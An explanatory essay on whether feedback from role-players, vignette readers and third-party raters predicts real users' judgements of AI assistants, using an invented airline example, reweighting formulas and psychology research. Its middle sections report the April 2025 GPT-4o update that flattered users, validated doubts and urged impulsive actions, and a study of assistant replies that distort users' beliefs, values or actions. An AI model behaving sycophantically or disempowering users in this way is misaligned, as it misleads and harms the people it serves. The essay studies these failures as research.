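# Does human feedback gathered in simulated conditions hold in real use?

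## Simulated feedback, real feedback and the ways one can match the other

Human feedback, in AI development, is any judgement a person makes of what a system did, such as a score out of five, a choice between two answers, or a click on a thumbs-down icon. Developers use it to compare systems and to train them. Some of it comes from people who used the system because they needed something, and some from people the developer paid to pretend they had a need or to rate someone else's conversation. Whether feedback from pretend users predicts feedback from real ones is an empirical question, and the answer depends a lot on what "predict" means.

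Before an airline puts an AI assistant on its website, a worker on a crowdsourcing platform, where people do small tasks for pay, might test it by playing a customer who wants a one-way ticket from New York to Seattle. She chats with the assistant for ten minutes, gets her imaginary ticket and gives the assistant a 5 in a survey. A few months later, the airline cancels a real customer's connection, and he contacts the same assistant from the departure hall. It finds him a seat for the next afternoon, and he gives it a 3.

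Her 5 comes from a simulated condition, a setting in which a person judges a system or an option without the real need, stakes or consequences. His 3 is real-condition feedback because he was using the system for his own purpose and has to live with the result. If the airline wants to know what stranded travellers will think of the assistant, ratings like his are the target judgement, which ratings like hers are supposed to predict. The two had different problems, so this one pair of ratings proves nothing about role-play. The worker's job has a real counterpart. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 paid participants play customers of an airline or a shop, and they acknowledge that this differs from pursuing a genuine need.

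### What developers do with the ratings

Besides scores, developers collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. They can use many of these judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers no person has seen. They then train the assistant to write answers that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them according to "reward signals", which can include user feedback, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Any quirk in the ratings therefore ends up in the model's behaviour.

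In an A/B test, the developer of a live product randomly assigns real users to the old version or the new one and compares the results. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a full launch and looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

### Why not simply ask real users?

Researchers use simulated conditions mostly because real conversations are hard to get. Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, who had run public dialogue systems themselves, list the work involved in *Beyond Turing* (2019): advertising the service, building a site or app that people want to visit, keeping servers running around the clock, and dealing with ethics review and privacy. Large companies have streams of real conversations but can't share them with outside researchers. Paid sessions are cheap by comparison, and the platform finds the participants. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues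 paid 530 participants £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes. That comes to about £5,500 in wages for 8,473 conversations, or 65 pence each.

An unreleased system has no users to give feedback. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that a lab needs to know how a model is likely to behave in real use before releasing it. An A/B test comes late for this because it already exposes part of the public to the model.

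Some situations are too rare or too harmful to wait for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about a hundred. It would also be wrong for a developer to wait to find out which answers make someone in that state worse. OpenAI had experts judge the model's responses to difficult conversations of this kind.

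### Four simulated conditions, from least to most like real use

In an imagined scenario, or vignette, a person reads a description of a situation and says what they would choose or think. For example: "The airline has cancelled your connection and its assistant offers you a seat tomorrow afternoon. How satisfied are you?" The assistant doesn't have to exist. Research on AI advice often uses a similar method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of people who make decisions with AI help, found that about a third of the studies imitated an AI system instead of using a real one, and that 20 of 22 relied on lay people or crowd workers. Fictitious tasks with little at stake may not represent real situations, according to the review. Survey researchers have studied this problem for much longer, and they use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what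 people say they would do or pay and what they actually do or pay.

A third-party rating is a judgement of a conversation by someone who took no part in it. Here there is at least a conversation to judge, and it may be a perfectly real one; what the rater lacks is any stake in it. The rater has to guess at somebody else's satisfaction, and people turn out to be unsure guessers:

- *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had paid annotators read pairs of dialogues and choose which system the user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option. Two annotators of the same pair gave the same answer 47.4% of the time.
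- *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported for their own posts with the labels that outsiders gave. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ran from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion and the annotator. These were posts and not chats with an assistant, so the figure carries over only loosely.
- Eskenazi and colleagues scored system replies themselves, once without seeing what the user said next and once with it. The blind score was too high, by the standard of the informed one, in 35.0% of cases and too low in 18.6%. The informed score is still an outsider's guess, though a better-founded one.

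In a role-play session, a person talks to the system live and pursues a goal assigned by the researcher. The materials can be elaborate, as in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), where each participant got a name, a numbered list of things to achieve, and facts about the character, including some that the character gets wrong. Unlike someone reading transcripts, the role-player experiences the assistant's delays and misunderstandings directly. But role-players have no personal stake in the goal. Eskenazi and colleagues reprint a dialogue in which a paid user asks a restaurant system for Eritrean food, the system asks for confirmation that any kind of food will do, and the user says yes. Someone who actually wanted Eritrean food would probably have objected. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, adds that a person told to buy a flight never really decides against buying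 it, so researchers can't learn from the session how many customers would have given up.

Trials come closest to real use when raters bring their own task. Participants in *PRISM-X* chose what to talk about within broad headings, such as "something important to you" or their emotional wellbeing, and one heading left the choice open. They could be genuinely interested in the answer, but they were still taking part because they were paid £12 an hour, and they had to think of something to ask.

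Eskenazi and colleagues define real users as people who have a personal need for what the system offers and a goal they set themselves. Their standard example is Let's Go, a telephone service that gave out bus times for the Port Authority of Allegheny County and recorded more than 170,000 calls over 11 years. Earlier payment doesn't disqualify anyone, so a crowd worker who tries a system for money, finds it useful and comes back unpaid counts as a real user on the return visit.

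### People who pretend and models that pretend

In all four conditions the judge is a human. A simulated user, by contrast, is a language model that plays the user, rates the system, or does both. Zhou and colleagues treat these two jobs separately, because a model might write convincing customer messages and still give unconvincing ratings. The literature uses "simulated" for both people and models, though the two can fail for different reasons. A person playing a role has ordinary human impatience but no real ticket to lose, while a language model has neither the impatience nor a stake in the outcome.

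"Simulation" can also mean a test with no pretend user. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that real people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They argue that most other pre-release tests cover too little, are unrepresentative, and are easy to recognise as tests. Their method shows how often a model will misbehave, but not what the user would have thought of the new reply.

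### Four things "it transfers" can mean

Suppose the airline has collected ratings under both conditions. Transfer, the agreement between simulated and real-condition feedback, could mean any of the following:

- Level. The average simulated rating equals the average real one.
- Ranking. The simulated ratings put competing systems in the same order as the real ratings do.
- Case by case. For the same conversation, or the same request, the simulated judgement is the one that the real user gives.
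- Result of training. A system trained on the simulated feedback does as well with real users as a system trained on real feedback.

If every judgement matched exactly, the level and ranking would match too. But a matching level and ranking would not guarantee that individual judgements match, as a made-up example with three assistants shows.

| Assistant | Simulated rating | Real rating | Difference |
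|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The role-players' scores are all 0.7 too high, but their ranking is correct. An airline that only wants to pick the best of the three can rely on them. An airline that launches anything scoring at least 4.0 would launch all three, even though none reaches 4.0 with real travellers. The ranking is still correct because the error is the same for all three. If the role-players had overrated B by only 0.1, its real score would be 4.1 and it would beat A.

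A language model used as a rater can give different scores from human raters but rank systems in the same order. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a test of assistants that serve groups of people, the model's average score was 0.13 below the score from the human majority, but the order of the three systems was identical. Three systems have only six possible orders, so the match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Some tests are not meant to predict how often something happens in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that its error rates on mental health and emotional reliance do not represent average traffic, because the company built those tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly.

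Averages can also agree while the individual judgements don't. Here is one assistant with five kinds of request, again invented:

| Request | Simulated rating | Real rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rebooking | 5 | 3 |
| Refund | 4 | 4 |
| Seat change | 4 | 2 |
| Lost baggage | 3 | 5 |
| Cancellation | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The level matches exactly, but the two columns agree on one request out of five and differ by an average of 1.6 points per request. Engineers who worked from the simulated column would try to fix cancellations, which real travellers rather like, and leave seat changes alone.

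*PRISM-X* contains a real case of this split, again with a language model standing in for people. Each human participant had talked to four models and ranked them. Kirk and colleagues then gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it go through the same experiment. Across all trials, the model strengths estimated from GPT-4o's responses correlated at 0.98 with those estimated from the humans' responses, and the four models came out in the same order. For single trials, they measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which here is the number of model pairs ordered alike minus the number ordered differently, divided by the six possible pairs. The average was 0.11, meaning that about 3.3 of the six pairs agreed, compared with 3 from guessing. People are not perfectly consistent either, but the participants' own scores and rankings agreed with each other at 0.57.

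In another version, GPT-4o ranked the models based on the human participants' actual conversations. Its agreement on single trials doubled to 0.22, but this time it swapped the top two models, which were close to begin with. So this version ranked the models less accurately even though it agreed more on single trials. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) found a similar reversal among ways of judging search results, where the method that agreed best with human labels was comparatively weak at ranking the search systems.

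Rankings are often more accurate than single judgements because random mistakes cancel out when averaged over many cases. Mistakes that consistently favour one system do not cancel out, and a ranking can look decent despite them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five language models as judges against human votes on about 4,000 head-to-head comparisons. Agreement on single verdicts was poor, with a median kappa of 0.217. The median judge still put 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes, though the worst did so for only 21. The study concludes that a ranking of nine systems cannot show on its own whether a judge's disagreements are random or systematic.

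A small systematic error does the most damage in training, because training pushes a model towards whatever earns a higher score. If role-players like long, cheerful answers slightly more than stranded travellers do, the difference might hardly show in a comparison of today's assistants, but a model trained on the role-players' ratings will learn to write such answers. Participants in *PRISM-X* did favour longer answers, with each additional 100 characters in a first answer associated with 1.57 times the odds of it being chosen.

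Kirk and colleagues trained models on ratings that participants had given in paid sessions two years earlier. The same participants preferred the trained models, which wrote longer, more flattering answers, to the untrained version. But both the training ratings and the test came from paid sessions, so the experiment can't show how well the models would do with people using them for their own reasons.

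Feedback from real use does not guarantee a good result either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had become too eager to please.

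## Choosing the real-world judgement to predict

The clicks that went into the GPT‑4o update came from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes, but this real-world feedback still misled the company. People can judge the same conversation several times and change their minds in between.

The airline has to choose which real-world measure of its assistant a role-player's rating should predict, because no rating can predict all of them if they disagree. The traveller whose connection the airline cancelled might tap a thumbs-up when the assistant finds him a seat for the next afternoon, then give it a 3 at the end of the chat. By his next trip, he may have heard from another passenger that a partner airline had seats on the evening of the cancellation, and decided that the assistant served him badly. On that trip, he either opens the assistant again or walks to the desk. The airline's records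 also show when he arrived and what the delay cost.

### What each kind of real feedback captures

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down within seconds, and the rating reflects whether the answer looked right and felt pleasant. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users often can't know yet whether the advice will work, and the ratings come only from those who choose to give them.

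A rating at the end comes minutes later and covers the whole conversation, including delays and repeated questions. By then, the user knows most of what matters about a task completed in the chat, such as changing a seat. If they wanted advice about a marriage or a medical symptom, though, they know hardly more than when they clicked.

Continued use takes days or months to observe, but it requires no survey and captures benefits that people might struggle to put into words. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly returns as a sign that the product is useful, but not time spent, because a short visit often means that the user got what they came for. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users, connects usage with the gains in agency that people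 perceive.

A perceived gain may not be real, and people also return to a chatbot out of habit, loneliness, or because the alternative, such as an airline's phone queue, is slower. In research on emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may use it more. Return visits are also a business goal, which is a reason for some caution when a company treats them as evidence of benefit. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted 5% more daily active users by the end of 2025.

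The user can judge the advice days or years later, after acting on it. This judgement reflects whether the advice worked by his own standards, but it mixes the quality of the advice with luck, since a snowstorm can cancel even a sensibly rebooked flight. Somebody also has to go back and ask him for it, because most chat products give him no occasion to volunteer it.

A measured outcome is something the developer can check without relying on anyone's opinion, such as whether the traveller arrived, whether the code ran or whether the symptoms went away. Some outcomes, such as code failing, can appear within seconds, but health outcomes may take years. Outcomes don't show how the person felt about the way he was treated. They also need a comparison, because a traveller who arrived late might have been just as late without the assistant. A developer can still test whether simulated ratings predict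 outcomes, although outcomes aren't strictly judgements.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. The April candidate combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, including the additional reward signal built from users' clicks.

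OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when doing so is dishonest. The company thinks the new signal likely amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It reports no experiment isolating the effect of the clicks.

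The candidate then went through review. Its results on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, were generally good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports, citing four OpenAI employees, that users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back daily. So immediate preference and continued use both favoured the launch.

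Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, dissented, saying that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good metrics, and it released the model.

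The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

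It isn't clear that the average user disliked the update. varunprajan, in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, quotes a press report that contrasts the contented A/B testers with OpenAI's most vocal users, who were hostile after release. The most vocal users aren't a random sample. Perhaps most people who opened ChatGPT that weekend enjoyed being agreed with. That would make the episode more worrying, because more clicks would then have made the update look even better.

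Simulated conditions did not cause this, because the A/B testers asked their own questions and bore the consequences of the answers. If OpenAI had paid role-players whose ratings perfectly predicted those users' clicks, the ratings would have supported the same launch. The expert testers came closer to the truth, although they had no use of their own for the answers. But this is only one case, and companies rarely publish cases in which a tester's hunch was wrong.

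OpenAI changed its testing afterwards:

- It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process.
- It committed to treating problems of behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early and comment on them.
- It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and to improve both its offline evaluations and its A/B tests.

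In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI concedes that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which changes the real-world judgement it is trying to predict.

### What users think before and after they act

The largest study to bear on this is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

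In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks whether her partner is being manipulative. Claude could distort her beliefs by confirming that he is without question. It could distort her value judgements by telling her to put self-protection ahead of communication. And if Claude drafts a confrontational message that she sends unchanged, she may have done something she wouldn't have done alone.

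After a filter removed purely technical conversations, another copy of Claude rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, a fairly lenient standard on such a short scale. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type.

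To measure users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these a thumbs-up. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than that average.

They then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and come back to say "it wasn't me". Approval was substantially below average when people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

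The study compared different conversations and didn't ask the same users twice, so the lower ratings don't show that people changed their minds. They also partly reflect how the categories were defined. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted actions and value judgements, and someone who regrets following advice will naturally rate it badly. People who regretted following advice but never returned to the chat don't appear at all. The researchers detected no case in the 1.5 million conversations where a value judgement had actually been distorted, so the rating for that group probably rests on few examples.

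Later ratings shouldn't be assumed to solve the problem, given what happened with false beliefs. Someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement may never discover the mistake, and could stay grateful for years.

The study also tested whether a reward model favours disempowering replies. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 artificial conversations that invited such replies, and kept the 360 most likely to get them. Claude then produced 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness picked the best. The raw clicks suggest a strong preference for disempowering replies, but the reward model's picks neither substantially raised nor substantially lowered their share. The model that graded the replies for disempowerment was inconsistent, which makes small effects hard to see.

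### Immediate approval, reflective approval or welfare?

People disagree about which judgement should count even when all of them are available.

The case for predicting immediate approval is that users know what they asked for, and nobody else has to decide what is good for them. For a joke, a recipe or the wording of an email, a later judgement would add little to the user's first reaction. Approval may be sincere even where it looks unwise. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings in their study could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. Overruling users also has drawbacks. In the interview *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, OpenAI's product head calls the decision to stop offering GPT‑4o after a later launch "a miss", and says the level of users' attachment surprised him. But the same kind of approval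 also helped to get the April update released.

Reflective approval is a user's judgement once he has seen the consequences or had time to consider them. Using it leaves the decision with him but delays it until he is better informed. This fits the view in *Who's in Charge?* that each person has to discover his own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for his risks disempowering him even if the aim is to help. The practical objections are that such judgements come late and in small numbers. A deeper objection is that if the assistant has changed what the user believes or values, his later judgement will reflect those changes.

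Those who would target welfare would measure whether the user is better off, whatever he thinks of the conversation. Their case is strongest for people who are deluded or in danger. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment. Welfare can also differ sharply from popularity. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained interaction with AI that found no discernible long-term benefits for psychosocial health or well-being.

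A developer can also measure a behaviour it considers harmful, without waiting for anyone to complain. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. It then created training data for the situations where sycophancy occurred most, and in relationship guidance Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

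Someone has to define welfare, usually the developer, and users may disagree with the definition. One of the artificial prompts in *Who's in Charge?* comes from a user who has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to just decide for him. One reply orders him to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to him. The study counts the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but the reward model scored it well above the second (0.838 against −0.139). Many people in that position would prefer the first reply, and it's hard to see how it would harm them.

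A reasonable choice depends on what the user can see when he gives the rating. If he can already see everything that matters to the decision, his immediate approval is good enough. If he will see the consequences later, it makes sense to wait and ask him then. If he may never see them, or might be harmed before he does, the developer needs an outcome or an expert's judgement, and should admit that it is overruling him. A developer can also combine these targets. OpenAI's revised process still uses A/B tests, but a serious behaviour problem can now block a launch even if users like the new version.

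### Writing the target down

It is not even obvious whose judgement to predict. Either the person who wrote a prompt or someone else could choose between the answers. The AI newsletter Interconnects calls this question "important and understudied", and conjectures that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and chooses the answer. Outsiders are not flattered by the answers, but they are poor at guessing how satisfied the user was.

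Before collecting any data, simulated or real, the team should write down whose judgement it wants to predict, about what, at what time and for which decision. For the airline, the note might read:

1. **Whose:** travellers whose flight the airline cancelled and who opened the assistant to rebook, including those who gave up halfway.
2. **About what:** whether, knowing what they know now, they would accept the same help again. Politeness doesn't count.
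3. **When:** three days after they reach their destination.
4. **For which decision:** whether to replace the current assistant with the new version.

The decision in the last line is between two versions, so the airline needs only their ranking in simulation to hold in real use. If its rule were instead "launch if at least 80% would accept the same help again", it would need the simulated percentage to hold too.

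The third line affects the design of the simulated session. A role-player who rates the assistant as soon as the chat ends has not taken a trip, although a researcher could show her an invented outcome before she rates it.

The date on the note matters because a team with five kinds of feedback and a launch planned for Friday can usually find one kind that favours launching. For the same reason, the note should list any problem that would stop the launch regardless of the ratings. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had to weigh its testers' unease against a successful A/B test.

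Sometimes the judgement a team wants will arrive too late. The airline could then use the rating at the end of the chat as a stand-in, but it would need to check both whether role-players' ratings match real travellers' ratings and whether those travellers' ratings match their opinion after the trip. More role-play can't help with the second check. Three days after travellers reach their destination, the airline would have to contact some of those who gave a rating and ask whether they would accept the same help again.

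## Why the same person may judge differently in real use

Suppose the airline now has both kinds of rating. At the end of the chat, 80% of role-players were satisfied with the assistant, but only 64% of real travellers were. (The numbers are invented.) Three differences could add up to this gap of 16 points:

- **Situations.** The role-players had easier tasks than the ones travellers bring.
- **People.** Crowd workers may be younger than the airline's customers, or more used to chatbots, and only some customers leave a rating at all.
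- **Judgement.** The same person, in the same situation, gives a different rating when the situation is real.

A statistician can often correct for differences in situations and people between simulated and real use without any ratings from real use, but correcting for a change in how the same person judges requires some of those ratings.

### Reweighting, and what it leaves behind

To correct for the situations, the airline sorts the simulated ratings by type of task, takes the average for each type, and combines the averages in the proportions found in real use:

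estimate = Σ p_real(s) × m_sim(s)

Here s is a type of situation, p_real(s) is its share of real use, and m_sim(s) is its average rating in simulation. The airline can get the shares from its logs, which record what travellers asked for even if they rated nothing.

| Task | Share of simulated sessions | Satisfied, simulated | Share of real use | Satisfied, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 30% | 85% |
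| Hard | 50% | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Overall | | 80% | | 64% |

The reweighted estimate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76%. So the mix of tasks explains 4 of the 16 points. If the role-players and the travellers are alike in every way that affects their ratings, the simulated condition explains the other 12.

The formula can't remove those 12 points because it still uses the role-players' averages. The true figure is Σ p_real(s) × m_real(s), with the travellers' averages instead. Subtracting it from the estimate leaves

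Σ p_real(s) × [m_sim(s) − m_real(s)] = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 12.

The shares in this expression are already correct. Hiring another thousand role-players would only measure m_sim more precisely.

The split between 4 and 12 depends on the order of the calculation. The airline could instead calculate how satisfied real travellers would have been with the role-players' mix of tasks. That gives 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 55 = 70%, so 10 points come from the condition and 6 from the mix. Both calculations are legitimate. They differ because the role-players overrate hard tasks by more than easy ones, so the effect of the condition depends on the share of hard tasks. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides up the drop in a predictive model's accuracy in a similar way, but compares the two settings on a shared mix of cases. With a shared mix of 40% easy and 60% hard tasks, the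 condition would account for 11 of the 16 points.

The same formula can correct for differences between people if s stands for a combination of situation and person, such as "hard task, first-time flyer". But the airline needs to know the relevant traits of both the role-players and the real travellers, and it needs some role-players of each kind. If no role-player is over 70, the airline has no average to reweight for travellers over 70. Any trait that the airline didn't measure, such as impatience, stays in the remainder and looks like an effect of pretending. So does any unmeasured difference between situations. For example, the "hard" task on a role-player's card might be a missed connection, while a real traveller who misses a connection might also have two tired children.

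*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) agrees that measured differences between a source and a target population can't fully explain why results differ, but argues that they can help predict how much of the gap they leave unexplained. This would be useful to the airline if it held for role-play, but I would be cautious about assuming it does, because role-players could match the travellers on every recorded trait without having a real flight to catch.

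### When a result may be carried over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formal account of when a reweighting like this is valid. They define transportability as a licence to transfer a causal effect, measured by experiment in one population, to another where researchers can only observe. They think researchers tend to list threats to such a transfer but rarely state the assumptions that would make it valid.

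In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and the researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x, y is the outcome, z is age, and the asterisk marks New York. This has the same form as the airline's formula, and demographers have used the method for about a century.

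Reweighting by z can go wrong if z is only a stand-in for what matters. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages earlier, the results carry over unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The airline could make the same mistake with the time of day. Travellers who open the assistant at 2 a.m. are mostly stranded, whereas role-players who log in at 2 a.m. are people who like working at night. Giving the night sessions more weight would make those role-players count for more in the estimate, but it would not show how stranded passengers judge the assistant.

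Pearl and Bareinboim tell such cases apart by drawing a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marked S points at anything that works differently in the two settings. The airline's diagram also includes the version of the assistant, the task and the rating. Arrows run from both the version and the task to the rating, and S points at the task because role-players get different tasks. The only route from S to the rating passes through the task, so the setting makes no further difference once the airline compares ratings for the same kind of task. Reweighting then gives the right answer.

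Having a real flight to catch changes how a person judges, so the diagram also needs an arrow from S straight to the rating. No task or trait that the airline could measure lies on this arrow, so reweighting cannot block it. Pearl and Bareinboim include a similar diagram, with a treatment, an outcome, and S pointing at the outcome. They call the treatment's effect "trivially transportable", meaning that researchers can work it out entirely from the target population's own data and the experiment contributes nothing. For the airline, that data would be real travellers' ratings.

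This is a worst case, because the theory allows any variable to change the effect of any other. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that stronger assumptions, such as effects that add up, would justify more conclusions. For instance, if pretending added the same 12 points to the ratings of the old and the new assistant, their ranking would still hold. Whether that is plausible depends on why people judge differently when they pretend. Psychologists have studied several causes, mostly in experiments without AI, and these causes don't all change ratings in the same direction.

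### Nothing at stake

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 volunteers £20 each and told them that another person was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. They could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken or stop it, and whatever they kept might be multiplied by up to ten. The other person was an accomplice, and the volunteers were watching recorded shocks they believed were live. The volunteers kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the experiment, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything.

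Intuition was no guide here. Of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

Different people made the real and the imagined choices, so the comparison can't strictly show that anyone's own judgement changed. The groups were of similar age, though, and the difference remained after adjustment for gender. The tasks also differed, since the readers answered one question and the volunteers made 20 decisions. In a follow-up, 15 people met the accomplice, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions with imaginary money and shocks. The amount they kept did not differ significantly from that in the real version. A comparison of such small groups could miss a moderate difference, but much of the original gap seems to have come from how little information the description gave. This result is more encouraging for role-play, where the person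 at least goes through the conversation, than for vignettes.

However, a realistic description doesn't always help predict how people will judge the real situation. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* asked people whether someone in a small game show should press a button. When the researchers staged the show, more people thought he should press it if he was a player than if he was in the audience. A realistic written description of the same show produced the opposite pattern, while a far-fetched dilemma about a train produced the same pattern as the staged show.

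A role-player has nothing at stake, which could distort her satisfaction ratings. If the assistant fails and she has to "wait" until tomorrow afternoon, she loses nothing, so she will probably rate it too high. She also gains nothing when it succeeds, so she may rate a success too low. The lack of stakes should therefore raise the average rating of an assistant that often fails, and could lower that of one that mostly succeeds.

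### No need of one's own

People with a real need know things about it that a role-player's instructions leave out. The instructions might be to ask for a one-way ticket to Seattle by tomorrow. A real traveller might also know that his sister's wedding starts at six and that he can't face another night in an airport hotel. An answer that meets every instruction will satisfy the role-player, even if it would be useless to the traveller. I expect role-players to give higher ratings than real users when the assistant overlooks an unstated need. They could also give lower ratings, since they may not see why an odd-looking answer is what a real user needed.

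Search companies have a similar problem because they traditionally pay assessors to judge results for queries that other people typed. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease had assessors bring queries from their own recent searches. This lets a researcher compare the judgements of the person who wanted the answer with those of someone who didn't.

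People predicting somebody else's decisions also seem to expect milder feelings than people deciding for themselves. *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?* describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the predictors anticipated less elation at good events and less disappointment at bad ones. If the same is true of people who rate conversations, third-party ratings should cluster near the middle of the scale.

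### Predicting one's own feelings

The reader of a vignette has to imagine how she would feel, which psychologists call affective forecasting. They have found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, an error known as the impact bias. *Time heals all wounds?* describes a study by Mellers and McGraw in which people predicted how they would feel about their grades, the result of a pregnancy test or their progress on a diet. They predicted stronger feelings than they later reported.

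*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main reasons why people mispredict their feelings. The first is focalism, which means concentrating on the central part of an event and forgetting everything around it. In an example from *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people looking forward to a holiday imagine the sunset over the beach but not the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. The second is immune neglect, which means underestimating one's own ability to cope and adapt. Both would make imagined ratings too extreme. Somebody reading about a cancelled flight would expect to be angrier than most travellers are by the time they get home, and somebody reading about a brilliant rescue would expect to be more grateful than they would really be.

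The impact bias may matter less for ratings than these studies suggest. *Using emotion to guide decisions* cites a meta-analysis and experiments in which people forecast their feelings about a specific event more accurately than their feelings in general. A satisfaction survey also asks about something specific. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* reports that recent work has found methodological problems in the studies that established the bias.

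A related finding, the hot-cold empathy gap, points the other way. People in a calm ("cold") state underestimate how much hunger, fear or craving will change what they want. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* cites a study by Sayette and colleagues in which smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a craving. People usually say they would pay more for something than they really pay, but the paper predicts the reverse when they are paying to avoid eating something disgusting. They should offer more when the food is real, because they underestimate their disgust when the choice is hypothetical.

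A cancelled flight is more like the disgusting food than like an ordinary purchase. Someone calmly playing the role of a stranded traveller will underestimate how much an exhausted one would give for a seat tonight, and so will rate an assistant that offers a seat tomorrow too highly.

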